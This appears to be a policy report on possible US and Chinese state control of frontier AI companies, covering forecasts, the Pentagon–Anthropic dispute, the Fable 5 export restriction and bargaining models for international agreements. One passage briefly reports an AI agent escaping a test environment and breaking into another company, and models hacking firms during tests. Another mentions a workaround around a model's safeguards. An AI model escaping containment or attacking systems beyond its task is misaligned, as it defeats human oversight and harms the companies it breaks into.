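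(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31%

The choice of three has little effect on the result, which would be 38% even if only the costly cases counted. How the researcher classified each case matters much more. Classifying one more of the eight costly innovations as government-controlled would raise the 38% to 50%.

War makes a bigger difference than cost. The researcher gave an illustrative figure of 20% if the next ten years are peaceful and 30% if the United States and China spend them in a cold war. But the years counted as war cover most of the twentieth century, and the peaceful years fall before and after them, so something else about those decades could explain the gap.

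Dating an invention raises a more basic problem. The study treats the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers were private inventors, so it ignores everything governments did with aircraft afterwards. The same approach applied to AI would record who first built a powerful system but miss a government takeover a year later.

### The 2025 workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy invited 26 people to a three-hour online forecasting workshop, and 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies. They gave private estimates, saw one another's reasoning, looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and then gave final estimates.

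Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. They had to assume that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035.

Under the strict definition of a government project, the government had to decide when to start and stop developing the system, acquire the finished model, and be free to use it as it wished. A law that let the president halt a dangerous training run would not be enough, nor would one that made companies hand over a copy of any model with military uses. Most of what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization would therefore not count as a government project.

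On average, the participants put the chance at 34%, with the experts averaging 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of an ideal, fully informed forecaster. The average range ran from 11% to 61%.

They divided the 34% among five routes:

| Route | Forecast | What would happen | An objection from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
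| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates or merges two or more laboratories | Rival companies may not work well together |
| Private contractor | 9% | One company agrees to build the system for the government | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One state laboratory does all the work | State laboratories lack talent and computing power |
| Nationalization | 4% | A company starts the work and a state laboratory finishes it | Officials may not see its importance until it is finished |
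| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one company to build the system | Companies are already trying to build it |

Two-thirds of the 34% therefore came from consortia and voluntary contracts, and only 7 percentage points came from the two openly coercive routes. Citing the workshop's 34% as a one-in-three chance of nationalization is a misreading.

The 4% for nationalization, by contrast, understates the chance of a government takeover because it covers only a transfer from one company to one state laboratory during the final project. If the government took over a company before that project began, the outcome would count as a government laboratory, and if it merged several companies, the outcome would count as a consortium. Seizing a company after the system was finished would not count at all, although two participants thought this more likely than a seizure during development.

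Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 would not have counted either, because it concerned technology the company already had. Five participants had thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary made great progress in AI, but Hegseth made his threat in a contract dispute with an American company.

Participants gave a 46% chance that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would run a government-led project, if there was one, and a 54% chance that civilian departments would. The main argument for military control was that national security would be the reason for having a project. One participant countered that secrecy rules might exclude the many foreign researchers AI companies depend on.

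### Why the choice of past cases matters

The organisers showed participants how often the government had led the development of similar American technologies. They had sorted 35 innovations into five reference classes, which are groups of past cases that share some feature with the event being forecast.

| Reference class | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
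| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
| Megaprojects | 78% |

Advanced AI belongs in all five classes, and history alone is not enough to determine how much weight each should get. The starting estimate is 23% for someone who sees advanced AI as the latest in a line of AI software and 78% for someone who sees it as a vast construction project. A simple average of the five is 52%. The organisers' statistical tool, with equal weight on each class, gave 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%.

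The figure for megaprojects needs particular care because high cost is a weaker sign of government leadership than it used to be. Megaprojects here are projects that cost more than 0.1% of national output in the years when they took place, or about $30 billion a year in today's economy. Few private companies used to be able to spend that much, so the government was usually behind such projects. AI companies and their investors now do spend that much. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis in which AI-related spending accounted for about 38% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, though some economists dispute the calculation.

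The earlier study arrived at only 28% partly because its reference class included inventions from other countries, such as the automobile, which the US government had no chance to control. The institute left these out. The institute's definition of government leadership was, if anything, stricter, so its higher figures probably come from its choice of cases.

Even the Manhattan Project, the most famous case, fits more than one category, because companies such as DuPont built and ran much of it under Army direction. The earlier study counted people on the project as government employees, and it found that the government had completed most of the innovations it controlled internally. The institute cites the project as a model for a consortium, and it found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms. The institute found no past case that fitted its narrow definition of nationalization.

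Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of this evidence, but their final average stayed far below the tool's 59%. People's first estimates closely predicted their last ones, with an R² of 0.9 out of a possible 1. R² would also be high if everyone had raised their estimate by the same amount, but the average change was small. The discussion did not make people more certain, as the average width of their ranges went from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1.

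A likely reason is that discussing the facts could not settle the disagreement. Participants could agree that AI is expensive, has military uses and comes mostly from private companies, and still disagree about which of these matters most. They also had to guess how future presidents would react to a technology that does not yet exist. In a separate tournament on risks to humanity's survival, experts and forecasters did not converge much either.

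### Forecasts since the workshop

Newer forecasts range from 13% to 40%, but they are about different events. In October 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). On another Metaculus question, which the institute quotes, forecasters gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". In June 2026 the price on a prediction market implied a 40% chance of US government control before 2030, according to Octagon AI.

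The prediction market covers a longer period, but that explains only part of the difference. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the 20% forecast implies about 7% a year and the 40% forecast about 13%. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came between the two forecasts and may have made control seem more likely. Market bettors and volunteers on the forecasting site may also interpret "control" differently, so the comparison is rough.

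A small shareholding is a much weaker form of intervention than a takeover, but in June 2026 FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 20% chance that the federal government would own any part of Anthropic by January 2027. The government was negotiating over a stake in OpenAI at the time, but apparently not with Anthropic.

Industry leaders disagree too. Alex Karp, head of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned in March 2026 that AI companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they destroyed office jobs and refused to help the armed forces. In June, Fortune (2026) reported, he told an interviewer that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the companies. Altman said in March that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Neither is a neutral forecaster, since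 Karp's company gains if others see working with the military as the safer choice, and Altman's has a great deal to lose from a takeover.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks that most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies but that nationalization has already begun. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, export controls and security vetoes as nationalization. By that standard, the United States began nationalizing its chip industry in the 1960s, when it was buying most of the industry's circuits and restricting their export. The definition is too broad to distinguish influencing an industry from running it.

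The politics has also changed since the early predictions, most of which assumed that the government would act out of fear of a foreign rival. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the large AI companies so that the public could share their profits. According to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, President Trump said that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a takeover if investors lose faith in the companies.

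The United States has acted in that kind of situation before. It took a stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG in 2008 and about 60% in General Motors in 2009, then sold its shares within a few years. Neither base-rate study includes such rescues, because both record who developed a new technology, not who later took over the company that owned it.

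## State control over AI companies in the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had seized a leading AI company, but each had shown that it could overrule one. American officials used laws written for other purposes, mainly defence purchasing and exports, because Congress had passed no law to control frontier AI. China has had rules specifically for AI services since 2023, and its officials can also pressure companies without publishing a rule.

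### Reporting duties and their repeal

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed the first federal reporting duties on frontier AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government how it protected the model and report the results of its safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations per second had to report its location. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about 12 days.

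Officials worried about what AI might soon be able to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Probably no model that existed in October 2023 exceeded the reporting threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, 2026). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The Trump administration went on to resist most proposals that might slow AI innovation.

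The government could still examine some models, but only with the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to federal testing before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the tests.

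### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models for classified work when it clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government argued that it should be able to use Claude in any way it considered lawful, as Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic* reports. Hegseth first threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Semafor explains that the Pentagon wanted to stop all its suppliers from doing business with the company. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

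Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to stop adversaries from sabotaging government systems through products the government buys. Anthropic said the Pentagon was using the laws to retaliate for its refusal, and sued in California and Washington. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation and the wider ban on government use. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

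Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful. The Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them (Fortune, 2026). In early September, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The separate case in Washington may explain why he could say this after the Pentagon lost in California.

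The armed forces' dependence on Claude explains why Anthropic's terms mattered to the Pentagon. It is also consistent with the threat to compel supply, but not with the designation, which would have driven Anthropic away. If the Pentagon found the terms unacceptable, it could have bought from another company, as Lin's March ruling left it free to do. Her finding that officials wanted to punish a critic better explains the designation.

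### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public, though no law required it to. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, then expanded the group to about 200 on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street executives about Mythos. The NSA began using the model even though its parent department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

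The Cairo Review argues that when Anthropic withheld Mythos, it conceded the main premise behind state control, that some AI capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But that premise need not lead to state control. In 1974, biologists paused their own experiments because they thought a technique might be too dangerous to use freely, and the government responded by attaching safety conditions to research grants.

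Because of Mythos, the administration changed its mind about reviewing models before release. It drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model (Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Trump called off the signing on 21 May, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

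Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government can choose together. This would let officials see a model before even its first selected users, although some news reports described the period as 30 days before public release.

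Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a licensing system. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed this but warned that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. OpenAI wanted mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI would gain commercially from this, because large companies could afford compulsory reviews more easily than small ones.

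### The restriction on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, for approved organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter forbidding access to either model by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

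Officials said the dispute began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the workaround made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough, and several people told the outlet that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

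Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws that the workaround revealed as minor and already known, and says other public models could find them without any workaround. The company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and others before release. Someone close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said officials had first asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details.

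Neither account is fully convincing. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which weakens its claim that capability alone drove the decision. Hegseth also celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the workaround was real. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocked it more than 99% of the time, and presumably would have used that filter at release if it had been available.

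### Whether access to a model is an export

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's use of export law unprecedented. The department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Its letter to Anthropic cited a provision of a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and a rule on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the restriction applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

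Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is legally difficult to treat access to the model as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. The Commerce Department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

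The government could reply that foreign companies can learn from a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay rejects this argument because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the ban on showing technology to foreigners, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, especially for the weights themselves. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

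The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The restriction lasted 18 days, and its legal basis remained uncertain.

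Government intervention had already affected OpenAI, which agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at first, after what it described as conversations with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for this limit. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term norm. The June order called the process voluntary, but it was starting to resemble an approval process because companies had just seen that officials could restrict a release they disliked.

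### The September accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies during tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House considered an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The White House also sent AI companies a draft of the standards that the June order required, but had not published the standards by the end of July.

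Trump chose self-regulation instead. On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to ensure that problems were fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Elon Musk, who also signed, described the arrangement as companies grading each other's homework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

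In December the companies accepted deadlines from a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They are to create the internal teams, hire auditors and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Emil Michael, who had insisted that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting that produced the deadlines.

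### Three bills and no federal law

Three proposals in Congress would give the government clearer powers. The first began as the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another proposal in the same package would have overridden, for at least three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised version by early December.

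*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that version with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy |
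| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with liability for unintended harm to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would change current practice less than it might seem, because the administration already influences releases informally.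 The act would mainly give officials a legal basis and companies a defined process.

None of these proposals is law. The June executive order is in force, but it directs federal agencies and leaves companies free to refuse. The September accord is not legally enforceable. The government can still use the laws it has used against Anthropic, despite Lin's ruling on how the Pentagon applied one of them. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI safety, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

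### Public equity

The proposals for public ownership differ greatly in how much control they would give the government. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company so that citizens could share in the profits from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% stake, collected through a levy that the largest AI companies would pay in stock. A 5% owner can usually do little more than vote at shareholder meetings, while an owner of half the shares can block most decisions and may be able to choose the directors. Neither proposal had become law by December 2026, although the government already owned part of Intel.

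Kalash thinks a small government stake could benefit AI companies as "political insurance" against harsher regulation or a breakup. That creates a conflict of interest, since a government that profits from a company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. He proposes that a separate public fund hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights, and that government ownership neither protect a company from regulators nor guarantee that it will be rescued.

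Under those conditions, public ownership would be a way to share profits but add little to state control. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a letter, which a passive shareholder could not have done. Sanders's proposal could give the government much more influence, depending on who voted the shares.

### How China steers its companies

Since August 2023, China has required any company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules deal largely with chatbot output that reaches the public, so fear of losing political control explains them better than a lead over the United States or fear of falling behind it.

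The state also influences who gets computing power and customers. Officials are pressing large state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, and according to The Cairo Review, China's latest five-year plan includes plans for the government to buy and lease computing services and coordinate their use nationally. A private AI company may depend on those facilities or want state-owned companies as customers, so officials can reward it for cooperating without ordering it to.

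Many private Chinese companies have internal Communist Party organisations, which give officials another way to pass on instructions. Regulators can also call in executives or give informal guidance. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. Beijing has also drafted export controls that CNAS, a Washington think tank, considers a possible turn away from China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

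The Chinese government's existing powers over AI companies may reduce its need to seize them. Ownership would let the state decide what a company develops, who can use its products and which foreigners can invest, but officials already have a say in all three. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that a takeover might also drive away researchers and make a company slower to try new ideas. China passed a law in 2025 to reassure private businesses, which suggests that its leaders see some value in keeping them private.

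The same powers would make a seizure easier, however, because a Chinese founder has little hope of defeating the government in court. Triolo's argument therefore depends on Beijing continuing to believe that private companies are better at innovation. He thinks Beijing might change its mind if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a major safety or political incident, or during a crisis over Taiwan. An American lead in some dangerous capability could also alarm Beijing. Even then, he expects Beijing to tighten licences and require companies to give the state access before it takes formal ownership.

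State guidance can harm the companies it is meant to strengthen. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, which is better evidence of control than any policy document. Most informal guidance leaves no public record, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies ignore it or persuade officials to change it.

Military use is also hard to compare, because both countries keep such work secret and public evidence is a poor guide to its extent. Triolo finds no evidence that China's AI companies are deeply involved in its military industry, but a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was assisting China's military and intelligence services. In the United States, Anthropic placed engineers inside the NSA to help with operations against China.

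### Whether control has escalated in stages

Events in the United States have not followed the order Triolo expects, in which the government first gets information, then a say over releases, and then military and intelligence work. Claude was in classified use before the government claimed any power to stop a model's release. The 2023 reporting duties ended more than 16 months before the much weaker system of voluntary access replaced them. Hegseth threatened to compel supply a little over three months before that system began.

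Most of these events took place before the essay appeared in the summer of 2026, so later events are a fairer test of its argument. Triolo expected the dispute over Fable to strengthen demands for clearer legal powers and formal review, and the bills in Congress support that prediction. He also expected companies to remain private while the government treated them more like essential infrastructure. The deadlines agreed in December fit that forecast, although the companies still choose whether to comply.

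Lin's August ruling moved in the other direction by limiting how the government could punish a company for its terms. Triolo's sequence mostly leaves out courts, so it makes the process look steadier than it has been. The Cairo Review essay also suggests that control may grow through improvised responses to crises, which fits the record better. Officials responded to Mythos, then to a workaround in Fable, then to AI agents that hacked other companies. Each time, they used whatever powers they had or relied on companies to cooperate.

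Fear of a dangerous capability explains more of the American steps than any other trigger. It motivated the 2023 reporting duties, the June order and the official case against Fable, and the hacking incidents increased pressure for the September accord. Military dependence explains the Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic. Rivalry with China shaped the chip controls more than this fear did, but no one has shown that Chinese access to Fable was the reason for its restriction. Domestic disputes over wealth and jobs better explain the equity proposals.

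The American lead in AI has mostly discouraged the government from controlling its own developers. Trump repealed Biden's reporting duties, citing innovation, and postponed the June order because he thought it might slow companies that were ahead of China. In 1946, Congress tried to protect the country's atomic lead by keeping knowledge and materials under government control. The government owned that lead, but private companies created the lead in AI, and officials fear that controlling them too tightly could lose it.

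## How a technological lead changes the incentive to sign

A government with a technological lead can gain from an agreement with its rival, but it will usually want terms that preserve the lead. This gives the rival reason to refuse or to wait for better terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that small changes in the gap between the leader and the next country may have a large effect on states' incentives when they sign. Agreement is difficult partly because the governments must decide how to divide the gains, and partly because each may doubt that the other will keep its promises.

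### Disagreement over which agreement to choose

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that in global communications, states mostly faced a choice among several possible agreements. Each was better for everyone than having none, but no agreement was best for all of them. Economists call such a set of options the Pareto frontier, because moving from one option to another helps one party only by hurting another. Krasner found that relative power did most to determine which option states adopted. Theories of international cooperation often start instead from a situation that is bad for everyone, which states could escape with better information or institutions.

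Very unequal power could also prevent any agreement. Krasner found that where states disagreed about basic principles and some were much stronger than others, the strong ones did as they pleased. His clearest examples are broadcasting and remote sensing, the observation of other countries from space. States did agree on how to divide radio frequencies, because even a powerful country could not stop interference by itself. Britain accepted radio rules in 1906, while it was still ahead in radio.

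By this reasoning, the size of a lead matters less than whether the leader can get what it wants alone. A country ahead in AI might win markets or military advantages without its rival's consent, but it could not protect itself alone from a catastrophe caused by its rival's AI. So it has more reason to negotiate over shared dangers than over advantages. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that states have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely, so negotiating does not prove goodwill.

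### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two countries compete for a prize worth 1, such as the economic benefits of very advanced AI. A race has a 0.2 probability of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and an agreement reduces that probability to 0.05. If there is no catastrophe, the leader wins the race with probability 0.8, and the loser gets nothing.

Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the leader. An agreement that gives the leader a share *s* of the benefits is worth 0.95 × *s* to it, so the leader needs a share of at least 0.64 ÷ 0.95 = 0.674. For the follower, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so it needs at least 0.168. These minimums add up to 0.842, which leaves 0.158 to bargain over. A deal is therefore possible, but not an equal split, because the leader would do better by racing.

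| Situation | Leader's estimate of its odds | Follower's estimate of its odds | Leader's minimum share | Follower's minimum share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree on the lead | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.674 | 0.168 | 0.842 |
| Both think they are level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.842 |
| Both are optimistic | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.758 | 0.337 | 1.095 |
| Only the follower expects to catch up | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.421 | 1.095 |

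As long as the two countries agree on the odds, the total stays at 0.842 however large the lead is. The lead changes how much each country gets but does not rule out a deal, whereas disagreement about the lead can. If the leader puts its chances at 0.9 and the follower puts its own at 0.4, together they want more than the whole prize, and no division satisfies both.

A leader also has more reason to sign when racing is more dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe in a race rose above about 0.41, even a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning would prefer an equal split. A government that doubts the danger will demand more, so a dispute about risk can block an agreement even when both governments agree on who is ahead.

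*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how computer hardware could support agreements, similarly concludes that a state with an 80% chance of winning may still gain by joining a treaty, and that the follower can offer concessions if equal terms do not attract the leader.

The illustration fits income from AI better than it fits military power. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that it makes little sense to treat a technology race as bargaining over shares of a pie, since the winner may suddenly gain enormous power. Governments can divide revenue or computing power in almost any proportion, but it is much harder to imagine one of them holding 67% of a decisive military advantage.

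### What happens when rivals learn the size of the lead

Sharing information about each country's progress might help when excessive optimism prevents a deal, but it can also make a race more dangerous if the talks fail. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each of two states decides how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows its progress. The winner then tries to use the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

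Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information makes the race safer than secrecy does, unless the race is highly decisive. Decisive races are also usually more dangerous.

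The effect of a larger lead also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work, which Trager also co-wrote, in which a larger lead increased the risk when the two states were very hostile and reduced it when they were not. A hostile follower may prefer a dangerous shortcut to certain defeat, whereas a friendlier one may be more willing to let the leader win.

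These results come from simplified models, and nobody has tested them on a real AI race. They still give negotiators a reason to consider agreeing on limits before finding out how close the race is, because two governments that discover they are nearly level with no limits in place may both speed up.

### Why a follower waits

The follower's chance of winning depends on its position when the race ends, which today's gap predicts only roughly. Suppose the follower expects to draw level within a year and is sure that nobody will finish before then. It then puts its chance of winning at 0.5 and wants at least 0.421 of the benefits. A leader that still puts its own chance at 0.8 can offer at most 0.326. The follower refuses, even though the offer is nearly twice the minimum it would accept if it put its chance at 0.2.

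Waiting is risky for the follower, because the leader might win during that year. In the illustration, the follower should accept the offer of 0.326 if it thinks the chance of the leader winning in that time is greater than 22.5%. The leader could try to persuade the follower that the race may end soon, but a follower that believed this might also race harder.

If the leader also expected to lose its lead, it would lower its demands immediately, and the two governments could agree on a nearly equal split. A shrinking lead therefore delays agreement mainly when the governments disagree about how fast it is shrinking, or when the leader will not make concessions now even though it expects to be weaker later. The leader's politicians may find such concessions especially hard to defend while their country is visibly ahead.

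In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe judged that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up with the United States, and thought that those who consider parity essential to arms control might well be right. The illustration supports the weaker claim that parity makes equal terms acceptable. It does not show that parity is essential, because unequal terms can also leave both countries better off.

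### Promises about future benefits

Even a fair division may fail if one country has to trust the other to deliver its share later. Suppose an agreement lets the leader finish developing a powerful AI system on condition that it shares the benefits. Once the system works, the leader may be strong enough to keep everything. The follower knows this when deciding whether to sign, so it will discount the promise. In the illustration, the follower can get at most 0.326 and needs 0.168, so it should sign only if it thinks the leader is at least 52% likely to keep its promise. If the leader offered less, the follower would need to be more confident.

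Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both governments would gain if the leader could bind itself, but the leader's reasons for keeping its promise disappear as its power grows. Benefit sharing is nonetheless a common proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it as an incentive for countries behind the frontier to join a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes binding commitments to share benefits as probably infeasible for technical reasons, and suggests looking at softer ones.

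*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that fear its AI would let it dominate them. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification meant to govern an AI model's behaviour. But current training methods do not always make models behave as developers intend, and the United States could presumably retrain the model. Being able to make binding commitments also carries a risk, because adversaries might coerce the United States into promising more than is reasonable.

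Compensating the follower in advance would reduce its need to trust the leader. The leader could hand over chips or give access to its models when the agreement took effect, but this might help the follower catch up, and the leader would then have to trust the follower's promise not to race. Setting a date for renegotiation, as Intelsat's partners did, would help less here, because a country with decisive military power might need very little from its rival.

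### When a small lead could be decisive

Shulman and Armstrong argue that AI would increase both the value of a treaty and the temptation to break it. They consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their successors and progress speeds up enormously. A lag of a few months might then leave a country many generations of technology behind. The first five countries to test nuclear weapons did so at intervals of three to eight years. If AI progress accelerated enough, a much shorter lead could let the leading country disarm its nuclear rivals.

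A treaty on AI that could cause an intelligence explosion would be more valuable than one on nuclear weapons, because developing such AI could expose every country to an accident or to domination by the winner, while deterrence makes another country's nuclear weapons frightening but tolerable. The treaty would also be harder to enforce. Governments can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement afterwards, but Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any sanctions.

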